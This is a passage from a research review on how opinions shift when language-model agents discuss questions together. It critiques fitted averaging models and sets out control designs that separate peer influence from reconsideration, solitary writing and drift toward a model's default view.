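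A small error is also easier to get than it looks. Once the five agents settle on the same score, every weighted average of their scores equals that score, so any set of weights predicts the later rounds perfectly. Those rounds therefore provide no evidence of who influences whom. The Friedkin–Johnsen fit also had 25 free parameters for 95 scores, which makes a close fit easier.

The individual weights look especially fragile. In a discussion among five different language models, DeepSeek V3's weight on Qwen2.5 was 0.76 in the DeGroot version and 0 in the Friedkin–Johnsen version. Both could be right because the prompts differed, but then neither is a stable measure of how much one model trusts another.

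A stricter test is to predict data that the fit didn't use. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports that the Friedkin–Johnsen model described ten rounds of discussion better than it predicted later rounds from earlier ones. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases and added to the DeGroot model a hidden "anchor", a fixed position that keeps pulling each agent toward it. For gpt-oss-20b, their model explained 61% of the variation in round-to-round changes in the fitted runs, but on unseen runs it did worse than always predicting the average change. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 86% in the fitted runs and 44% in unseen runs, still far above the roughly 5% that the two classical models explained.

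### Opinions that leave the starting range

The three classical models all make the easily checked prediction that no agent in the example can ever go below −0.6 or above 0.9, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers in it.

Real agents can move outside the range of their starting values. In one of Pokharel and Dantu's runs, the probability the agents gave to COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting value. Small overshoots mean little, because each run had three starting readings and 15 later ones. With random variation alone, the highest of the 18 would be a later one 83% of the time. Overshoots of more than 0.10 are more informative, and they occurred in 77% of the runs with Llama and in about a quarter of those with the other two models.

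Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured single steps directly. Eight language models received a position of their own and a message from a peer, and Dhayalkar computed the weight each gave the peer:

$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the agent's positions before and after the message and $x_j$ is the peer's position. An agent that starts at 0.4, hears a peer at 0.6 and moves to 0.5 has a weight of 0.5. If it moves to 0.3 instead, the weight is −0.5. Dhayalkar found negative weights, which no averaging model allows. Bounded confidence doesn't help, because it only changes which opinions go into the average. None of the eight models had more than 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

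One way to let opinions leave the range is to add a pull toward a view that all copies of a language model share. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, used

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_a\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \lambda_0\,x_i(0) + \lambda_b\,b,$$

where $b$ is the shared default view and the weights $\lambda_a$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_b$ add up to 1. In groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control, including $b$ cut the error in predicting the average opinion of unseen runs by up to 88%. For several combinations of language model and topic, an equation with no interaction in it at all predicted best. The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of the stance they had been assigned.

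Probine and colleagues warn against treating $b$ as a direct measure of a model's opinion, because it may also reflect the prompts and the method used to score messages. But a pull of this kind is consistent with *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that agents reached a different consensus from the one the DeGroot model predicts, and that topic-specific biases strongly influenced it. Agents in denser networks agreed faster. In Dhayalkar's simulations of 10,000 agents, however, the network explained almost none of the variation in groups' final positions. Both findings can be true if who talks to whom affects how quickly agents agree more than what they agree on.

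### Physics of Agents

The largest of these studies, *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use averages. It simulated over 10,000 communities, nearly all with 32 agents, which answered a two-option question over eight rounds. Some questions were competition mathematics problems, and each agent had the worked solution to a different problem as its expertise. Others were political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", and each agent had a persona based on a real person's profile. A fixed network determined who heard from whom. The prompts grouped incoming messages by whether the agent tends to agree or disagree with their source.

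El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Let $s_i$ be agent $i$'s answer (+1 or −1) and $g_i$ its own leaning on the question. $J_{ij}$ is +1 if agents $i$ and $j$ have a friendly tie, −1 if they have an unfriendly one and 0 if they don't communicate. The total pressure in the community is

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j - \sum_i g_i s_i.$$

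It is low when agents agree with their friendly neighbors, disagree with their unfriendly ones and follow their own leanings. Agents tend toward answers that lower it, but not with certainty. The version that predicted best gives the two kinds of neighbor separate weights:

$$P\big(s_i(t+1)=+1\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}}, \qquad h_i = a\,F_i(t) + d\,U_i(t) + g_i.$$

$F_i(t)$ is the sum of the friendly neighbors' current answers, $U_i(t)$ is the same sum for unfriendly neighbors, and $a$ and $d$ are fitted weights. If $a = 1$, $g_i = 0$, and an agent has three friendly neighbors, two answering +1 and one answering −1, then $h_i = 1$ and the agent answers +1 with 73% probability.

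The fitted $a$ was always at least 0.99. The fitted $d$ was much smaller but positive in six of eight cases, so agents usually moved slightly toward even the sources they supposedly disagreed with. This helps explain why communities tended more toward consensus than toward splitting into two opposing camps.

The table compares the model with three baselines on questions that weren't used for fitting. The ranges cover four language models and both types of question. The measure is balanced accuracy, which gives changed and unchanged answers equal total weight. With ordinary accuracy, a rule that always predicts no change would score well because changes are rare.

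| Prediction rule | Next answer (%) | Whole run from the first answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers never change | 50 | 53–65 |
| Own leaning only | 45–61 | 45–61 |
| Own leaning and group average | 54–74 | 55–68 |
| Social-pressure model | 75–86 | 61–77 |

The model has a clear advantage in predicting the next answer, but its advantage in predicting whole runs is smaller and depends on the measure. A simpler baseline had higher plain accuracy on unseen networks in six of the eight combinations of language model and question type. Whole runs are hard to predict partly because of chance, since communities with identical agents, questions and networks often reached different outcomes. The model did better at predicting how common each kind of outcome would be, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

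On mathematics problems, communities switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse, and friendly neighbors with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one. On political statements, which have no correct answer, communities drifted to the right with three of the four language models. The share of communities that leaned right rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma-3n-E4B, from 52% to 67% with Qwen3.5-9B and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed near 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures come from only 12 statements. El and colleagues also chose questions on which the agents' first answers varied a lot, so the results probably overstate how much discussion moves opinions in general.

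Something about the messages must have caused the drift, because the agents had no memory between rounds. Without messages, they would have faced the same prompt each time, and their answers would have varied only at random. It is less clear that the messages persuaded the agents. Each agent was asked whether its persona was more likely to agree or disagree, and told that the persona tends to agree with certain sources. An agent could simply infer from those sources' messages what such a person would think.

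The lack of memory also means that no agent revised a stored opinion. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) reports data suggesting that influence between agents in another setting also depended only on the current prompt. The classical equations assume that an agent carries $x_i(t)$ from round to round. A language-model agent does this only to the extent that the software puts earlier text back into its context.

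### Three explanations of the same curve

A model that fits well summarizes many conversations in a few numbers and can forecast, for instance, how many rounds a group will need to agree. But it can't identify the cause of the movement, as the three-agent example shows.

The Friedkin–Johnsen result of −0.25, 0.05 and 0.50 could come from persuasion, with each agent giving half its weight to the group's average and half to its starting view. It could also come from compliance, with the agents still holding −0.6, 0 and 0.9 in private but announcing a compromise between their private view and the average public answer. Or the agents could ignore one another. If the language model's default view is 0.1 and each agent moves halfway from its starting view to that default, the result is the same. All three explanations give identical public answers in every round, so a longer conversation wouldn't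 distinguish them.

The explanations predict different private answers from the first agent. They also predict different public answers from it if a new third agent starts at −0.3 instead of 0.9.

| Explanation | Public answer | Private answer | Public answer with the new third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Compliance | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| Pull toward a default view | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

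Researchers can therefore separate influence from a default view by varying who takes part. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) does this for six language models, as the next section describes.

Varying the participants doesn't separate persuasion from compliance, because both produce the same public answers. In *Stochastic Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure in Arbitrary Networks*, Tang, Adler and colleagues (2023) study a model of compliance in which hidden beliefs never change but declared opinions respond to the neighbors, and they stress how hard it is to infer the beliefs from the declarations. Pokharel and Dantu tried to distinguish persuasion from compliance by testing whether an agent's anchor moved during a discussion, but five rounds gave too little data to draw a conclusion. Even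 with more rounds, the anchor would have to be inferred from what agents said to one another, whereas a private answer can be collected directly.

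## Experiments that compare agents with and without interaction

Researchers need a no-interaction control to find out what agents would have said without a discussion, because a model fitted to the discussion can't show this. Three studies published in 2026 used such a control, and their results depend heavily on what the control agents did while the others were talking.

### What a before-and-after difference contains

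Suppose the budget agents give the library 60% on average before a discussion and 45% afterward. Part of that drop may come from reconsideration or from the agents' own writing. If agents in a control group go from 60% to 55% without any discussion, the effect of interaction is

$$(45-60)-(55-60) = -10$$

points, not −15. If the control group rises to 65% instead, the effect is −20, and the before-and-after difference understates it. The subtraction assumes that the only thing the control agents missed was the interaction.

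Some models vary their answers much more than others when asked the same question again. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs in which models answered attitude questions in the role of survey respondents. On one question, agreement between the runs was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.97 for Gemini 3 Flash, where 1 is perfect agreement. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that repeated runs are needed even at a temperature of zero. Tiny differences in how computers round numbers, or an unannounced update to the model, can still change an answer.

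An agent's own writing can also change its stated attitudes. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its stated attitude toward him changed substantially afterward. The change was larger when the prompt let it choose which essay to write. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that even neutral text about work raised the probability of choosing remote work by about 8 percentage points.

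A control can also change the meaning of an earlier finding. Dhayalkar's agents often moved outside the range of the opinions they heard, but the same models also moved when asked for their positions again with no message from a peer. For Llama-3.1-8B, 41.4% of updates left the range, but only 3.7% did so against the direction in which the model drifted by itself. Peers may have contributed to the other updates that left the range, but the model's own drift could also explain them. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 38.0% of updates still left the range against the direction of the model's own drift.

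### Agents with assigned opinions

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) had groups of ten agents discuss government subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a statement for all the others to read and then rated six survey items from 1 to 7. Three items favored subsidies and three opposed them, and the combined score could range from −1 (against subsidies) to 1 (for them). The software also reminded each agent of its own recent opinions. In the control, agents with the same personas and reminders filled in the same questionnaire for 20 rounds but neither wrote nor read statements.

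In one version of the experiment, five agents had personas strongly for subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considers them a moral necessity, and five had personas strongly against them, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. The table shows how far the average agent ended from its starting score and how many agents were still on their original side after the discussion. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side in all five models tested.

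| Model | Average movement without discussion | Average movement with discussion | Still on own side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

The same discussion format hardly affected GPT-4.1's agents, but 40% of Claude Opus 5's agents left their original side. Probably fewer than 40% changed their minds completely, because only 20% crossed the midpoint. The other 20% most likely finished exactly on it, which also counts as leaving their side. Without any discussion, Claude Opus 5's agents still moved by 0.26 on average, about half as far as they moved with it.

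For every model except GPT-4.1, these figures come from three runs per condition. That is too few to reach conventional statistical significance in the permutation test described earlier, although a gap between 100% and 60% would be surprising if it arose by chance. It is less clear what an agent gives up when it switches sides, because the researchers assigned its opinion. The agent may have stopped playing the climate scientist and returned to the view the model would express without a persona.

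The researchers also tested six models with milder personas, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric vehicles are practical. These agents' starting opinions were spread evenly from one side to the other. The main measure was the standard deviation of opinions within the group, which started at 0.47. In the table, the control figures for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5 were published, and the other four are calculated from the published differences.

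| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Before-and-after change with discussion | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.16 |
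| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.39 | −0.08 |

All six groups of agents were closer together after discussion than before, but discussion did not cause the convergence in every group. Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as much without discussion, and Claude Sonnet 5's converged more without it. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart when they had no discussion, so the effect of discussion on them was twice the before-and-after change.

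Claude Opus 5's agents in the control did not see one another's views, so something they had in common must have made their views converge. A likely cause is a default view shared by all copies of the model, like the one in Probine and colleagues' equation. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann estimated such biases separately from the effect of interaction. They likewise found that conversations converged quickly on a shared position and that the effect of interaction faded.

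The control also casts doubt on one of the study's conclusions. When the researchers gave agents group labels and told them each group's position, the spread among GPT-4.1's agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which the researchers describe as outright polarization. But the same agents had reached 0.60 without any discussion, so the labels may only have kept discussion from narrowing the spread.

Models also differed in whom their agents chose to listen to. When agents could name the peers they took seriously and read only those peers' statements, GPT-4.1's agents picked others with similar opinions, and their final spread was 0.44 instead of 0.34. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents showed no such preference. Differences between models seem fairly stable, since the six models' final spreads after discussion ranked in much the same order on another issue, a four-day working week (rank correlation 0.83). A result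 from one model is therefore weak evidence about how AI agents in general respond to discussion.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their control neither wrote statements nor received other agents' messages. Any effect of writing therefore counts as an effect of discussion. Writing statements for its own side would more plausibly strengthen a committed agent's view than weaken it, so writing probably doesn't explain why agents left their side, but it could matter a great deal for smaller changes.

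### Identical copies and solitary writing

Zheng and colleagues directly measured the effect of writing. They started with eight copies of Qwen3-122B, identical except for a private briefing. In their workforce scenario, for instance, four copies received a briefing that emphasized efficiency and technology, and the other four received one that emphasized training and support for employees. For 30 rounds, the agents held six-turn conversations in pairs, each with a copy that had the same briefing. The agents took the BFI-10, an unrelated personality questionnaire, before and after these conversations.

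Agents in one control group received the briefings and took the questionnaire twice but did nothing in between. Agents in another group wrote alone. In each of the 30 rounds, they reasoned about the budget, reconsidered it from another angle and then stated their current view. They were told not to address, quote or imagine another person. The discussions and the solitary writing each took 720 model calls per run, plus 240 to update the agents' memories.

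The table shows the average drift in their BFI-10 scores.

| Condition | Community grant scenario | Workforce scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing and solitary writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefing and discussion | 1.68 | 1.63 |

The study's main result is the difference between discussion and the briefing alone, which was 0.917 units in one scenario (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in the other (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. The difference was even larger (1.23 and 1.09) when the researchers repeated the questionnaire at a temperature of zero, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain it.

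But solitary writing added 0.688 and 0.713 units, about three quarters as much as discussion, and both increases were statistically significant. Discussion added only 0.230 units more than solitary writing in the grant scenario (p = 0.14) and 0.200 more in the workforce scenario (p = 0.39).

The experiment therefore supports only a weaker form of the headline claim that social interaction changes the agents. Thirty rounds of conversation do change answers to unrelated questions, compared with doing nothing, but the experiment doesn't establish that the other agents cause the change. This also weakens the argument in the paper's title, that social interaction makes copies of a model stop being independent of one another. An agent that drifts because of its own writing can remain independent of the others, so the drift is weaker evidence of lost independence the more of it solitary writing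 explains.

The results also don't show that the other agents had no effect. The 95% confidence intervals for the social difference run from −0.03 to 0.48 and from −0.10 to 0.51, so the other agents could account for anything from none of the headline effect to about half of it. Averaging the published results of the two scenarios gives a difference of about 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11, which is suggestive but inconclusive.

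The writing and discussion conditions also differed in ways that could affect the results. Zheng and colleagues equalized the number of calls but did not record how much text the discussions produced. If discussing agents wrote more, the comparison overstates the effect of interaction. But the researchers also asked the solitary agents to reconsider and report any change in their view, which may have encouraged more change than a conversation would.

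Peers had a clearer effect on the agents' wording. In the grant scenario, agents who talked to each other described their views in increasingly similar words compared with agents in the other group. This similarity stayed flat among agents who wrote alone. Compared with the briefings alone, the discussions also widened the gap between the two groups' budgets, by about 7 percentage points for education. A budget is much closer to a preference than a personality questionnaire is. However, the published comparison with solitary writing covers only the questionnaire and the wording, so it is unknown how much of the 7-point effect came from other agents.

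Zheng and colleagues tested five more models with the same numbers of runs as the main model, but without solitary writing. The table shows how much more the agents drifted with discussion than with the briefing alone.

| Model | Community grant scenario | Workforce scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.65 | 1.29 |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 0.63 | 0.84 |
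| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The small figures for GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.7-Flash mean different things. GPT-4.1-mini's answers barely changed with or without discussion. GLM-4.7-Flash had an average drift of 4.15 even without discussion, not far from the 5.67 that random answers would produce, so the questionnaire could hardly have detected an effect of discussion.

Interaction can account for most of a change. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts about a disputed news story and tracked what share of the important ones still appeared in their texts. With GPT-4.1 agents, the share fell by 19.2 percentage points after three rounds of revising alone and by 67.8 points after three rounds of discussion, so more than two thirds of the loss came from interaction. However, the study measured what the agents mentioned, and an agent can drop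 a fact from its text without changing its preference.

### Sorting changed answers by cause

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used controls to classify individual answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

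Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, each starting from its original answer. When the prompt showed only that answer and asked the agent to reconsider, 37.0% of answers changed. This rose to 46.9% when the prompt also showed the other four agents' answers, and to 50.6% when it added their reasoning. The following breakdown compares the three calls for each pair.

| Pattern | Pairs | Share |
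|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Stable until it saw the reasoning, then adopted a peer's answer | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call the pattern in the first row "reconsideration instability" and the one in the second row "strict conformity". Strict conformity occurred in 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs that were stable when the agent reconsidered alone.

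Showing the other agents' answers raised the overall share of changed answers by about 10 percentage points, which is less than the 18.5% of all pairs that count as strict conformity. The figures differ because the answer changed only with the peers' answers in 1,094 pairs and only without them in 581, and subtracting the overall rates offsets one group against the other. In some of those 581 pairs, the agent may have kept its answer because peers agreed with it. But if GPT-4o's answers vary from one call to the next, chance would produce both kinds of pair, and some of the apparent conformity would be random.

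In a separate check on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, identical calls with no peer information gave different answers 22.4% of the time. A second solitary call would help to correct for this variation. Researchers could count how often agents that were stable in the first solitary call switched to a peer's answer in the second without having seen it. Subtracting that rate from the 29.3% would give a better estimate of the peers' influence.

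Hao and colleagues provide more direct evidence in another experiment that varied only the peers' answers, keeping the question and the agent's own wrong answer the same. Of 250 agents, 5.6% gave the correct answer when none of the four peers had it. The figure rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Random variation would have been about the same in all four conditions, so it can't explain the increase. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Agents endorsed falsehoods 14.2% of the time without peers, 9.0% after reading only correct peer answers and 32.6% after reading only wrong ones.

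The wording of the control prompt also matters. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its GPQA-Diamond answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to answer again and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider. A study that used "answer again" for the control and "reconsider" for the discussion would mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of interaction.

On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus could see other agents' answers, it changed 47.8%. A before-and-after comparison would attribute these changes to the other agents, even though seeing their answers made Qwen3-Plus change fewer answers than it did when reconsidering alone.

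The 487 pairs in the third row suggest that reasoning has an influence beyond the answers, but some of that influence may come from text that only looks like reasoning. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. In each case, a single peer presented the same wrong answer in different ways. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer.

| What the peer presented | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
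|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text with no real argument | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. The plausible argument worked better than generic text on all three models, though it was also about 100 tokens longer.

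### What carries over to preferences

MMLU-Pro questions have correct answers, so an agent that is unsure about a physics problem has good reason to treat four other agents' answers as evidence. But if three agents prefer the footbridge, that doesn't show that the fourth should prefer it too. The 37% and 29.3% therefore can't serve as estimates for preferences. They also aren't general rates for factual questions, because the copies of GPT-4o disagreed on only about a fifth of the questions, presumably the ones they found hardest.

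The method is easier to apply elsewhere than the numerical results. Starting from the same first answer each time, an agent can answer a preference question again with no new information, with other agents' positions, and with their reasons. If the question is about how to divide a budget, researchers would have to count how often agents move toward the other agents' average instead of how often they adopt a particular answer. A control is even more important in that case, because an agent that moves at random will move toward the average about half the time.

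Group averages can hide individual changes in either kind of question. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote was correct on 77.35% of all questions both when agents had reconsidered alone and when they had read one another's reasoning. Reading one another's reasoning changed 107 majorities from wrong to correct and 107 from correct to wrong. In the budget example, the group's average could likewise stay at 60% while agents who favored the library and agents who favored the footbridge swapped preferences.

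*Reading Too Much into Context* provides more direct evidence that other people's positions can change an AI model's stated preferences. Replacing a Reddit comment with one that took the opposite side changed the probability that a model would choose an option by 56 percentage points for a housing decision, 40 for an energy decision and 28 for a decision about work. Both versions expressed an opinion on the same topic, so reading about the topic can't alone explain the difference. But the models read the comments without being able to reply, so these results don't show how a back-and-forth discussion would affect their preferences.

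### Five conditions for one experiment

The three designs together suggest an experiment with five conditions, each adding one thing to the one before. The library shares in the table are invented, and the agents start at 60%.

| Condition | What the agent does before it answers again | Library share | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated asking | Nothing new | 58% | Reconsideration (compared with the starting share) |
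| Solitary writing | Writes as much as it would in a discussion | 53% | The agent's own text |
| Others' positions | Also reads what other agents prefer | 50% | Exposure to positions |
| Others' reasons | Also reads their arguments | 48% | Exposure to reasons |
| Full interaction | Also replies and receives replies | 45% | Back-and-forth discussion |

In this example, the drop is 15 points, and other agents account for 8 of them (from 53% to 45%). Three studies ran some of the five conditions, but none ran them all. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran versions of the first and last conditions, and Zheng and colleagues added solitary writing. Hao and colleagues tested reconsideration, positions and reasons in a single round, but not full interaction.

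The conditions should start from the same saved copies of the agents and run separately, so that one doesn't influence the next. The final question should be worded the same way every time. Some groups should read positions in favor of the library and others positions in favor of the footbridge, because any effect of the positions should then reverse direction. The condition with reasons should be compared with one that uses generic text of the same length, or researchers could mistake a response to longer messages for a response to arguments.

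Researchers can isolate the effect of replying by giving agents that only read the messages from a discussion another group has already held. Readers and participants then see similar text, but only participants can affect what comes next. Matching exposure can make an apparent social effect disappear. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that a shared feed made agents' wording more alike, but that messages from distributed sources had no reliable advantage once exposure was matched.

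Such an experiment would need many more runs than these studies used, because each run counts as one observation. If the social differences in Zheng and colleagues' experiment are real and as large as they appear, detecting them with 80% probability would take roughly 20 runs per condition in the grant scenario and 50 in the workforce scenario. Their experiment had eight runs with discussion and five with solitary writing in each scenario.

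## Experiments on moral and political discussion and on planted views

The direction an agent's answers move is a clue to why they moved. If an agent moves toward a view that nobody argued for, something other than persuasion must be the cause. Moral and political questions are useful for studying direction because many language models lean one way on them before discussion starts.

In some of these experiments the agents have no persona, so the results concern the model's own answers. In others, each agent plays a character, such as a conservative voter, and an agent that changes sides may just have stopped playing the part.

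### Moral judgments without a persona

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,000 everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose the cases on which human commenters disagreed most. In one case, a woman objected when her partner accepted thanks for a restaurant meal paid for from their joint account. A model could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

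In the synchronous format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. All percentages in the table are shares of the 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed verdict at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
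| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 46.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict, while Claude changed its own in 83% of its disagreements with GPT-4.1. In their first verdicts, GPT-4.1 cleared the writer in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Discussion with GPT-4.1 therefore probably made the joint verdicts more likely to clear the writer.

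But these rates overstate persuasion. Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2% of the dilemmas it discussed with GPT-4.1, but the two reached agreement after an initial disagreement in only 29.0%. Since GPT-4.1 hardly moved, Gemini must have switched to a verdict GPT-4.1 didn't share in most of the other 12% of dilemmas. A model could make such switches just by reconsidering, and the experiment had no control in which a model reconsidered alone.

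In the round-robin format, the models answered in turn, so the second had read the first one's verdict. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately in about 40%, fewer than the 66% in which they agreed without seeing each other's verdicts.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one statistical model to both formats. If GPT-4.1 had given a verdict in the previous round, its odds of giving it again were 8.3 times as high (4.5 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini). If another model had given a verdict earlier in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of giving it too were 8.7 times as high (5.2 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude). Of the three models, GPT-4.1 was thus the most easily influenced before it had answered and the most resistant to changing its answer afterwards. A study that counted only changed answers would miss most of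 the influence on GPT-4.1, because that influence occurred before it had answered.

The researchers also had a separate model label each explanation with up to five of 48 values. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and boundaries, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often cited values of personal liberty that GPT-4.1 had cited first. In discussions that began with disagreement, the overlap between two models' values grew by 30% to 60% if they eventually agreed and by 6% to 17% if they didn't. But models cite values to justify a verdict, so adopting a new verdict could be enough to change the values they mention. The evidence of a change in values would be stronger if a model also applied its new values to a different dilemma.

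Discussion can also change answers when the participants start with the same opinion. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas in pairs or threes. The agents rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. They discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgment, and then reflected on it privately. Agents in the solo condition rated the dilemmas without discussing them.

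For all six models tested, groups rated such acts as more acceptable than single agents did. In personal dilemmas, which involve harming someone directly, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings didn't change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person and saves many. The estimated effect, in log-odds, ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3 27B. For GPT-4.1, it was significant only in groups of three.

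Averaging can't explain this shift, because copies of one model start with the same average rating and would keep it if they only moved toward one another. A pull toward the model's default view can't explain it either, if the default view is whatever the model answers alone. A more likely rival explanation is the agents' own text, because group members wrote for six rounds and the prompts repeatedly invited them to reconsider.

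The kind of moral change that occurred is also unclear. Human groups shift in a similar direction, apparently because they become more sensitive to consequences, but Keshmirian and colleagues found that the pattern varied between models. Llama 3.3 groups became more favorable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which a utilitarian would reject. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that impartial concern for everyone's welfare rose across the six models as a whole, but their estimates for the individual models are negative for five of them.

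### Like-minded agents that leave their side

In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) used personas to create pairs of agents with the same stance on a polarizing topic. The agents often abandoned that stance, particularly when both had started out conservative. Neither agent had an opponent, so persuasion should have left their views unchanged or made them more extreme.

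In the preprint of the same study, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2025) describe tests of seven models on eight topics. The changes were abrupt and became more likely as the conversation went on. For most of the models, standard political questionnaires did not detect the bias. A model's questionnaire answers may therefore poorly predict the positions its agents hold after a long conversation.

Agents may drift because the persona wears off and the model's default view takes over. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) tested this explanation. Agents with partisan personas drifted toward the position of an agent without a persona, even when they talked only to their own side. The researchers then changed the default by fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected text) to favor a particular viewpoint, and the partisan agents' behavior shifted in line with the new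 default. This is better evidence than a resemblance between the agents' final views and the default, because the researchers manipulated the suspected cause.

A pull toward the model's default view doesn't explain every case. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one of two Republican agents typically ignored its persona and argued the other side. That could be a pull toward the default, but the agent may also have switched sides because a debate needs an opponent. When a neutral agent joined, pairs of Republican agents became more extreme on illegal immigration, and pairs of Democratic agents became more extreme on gun violence and abortion. A neutral agent that voiced the model's default view should have moderated their attitudes. Drift isn't always in a liberal direction, either, since El and colleagues' communities moved to the right with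 three of four models.

### How a default view can look like resistance to persuasion

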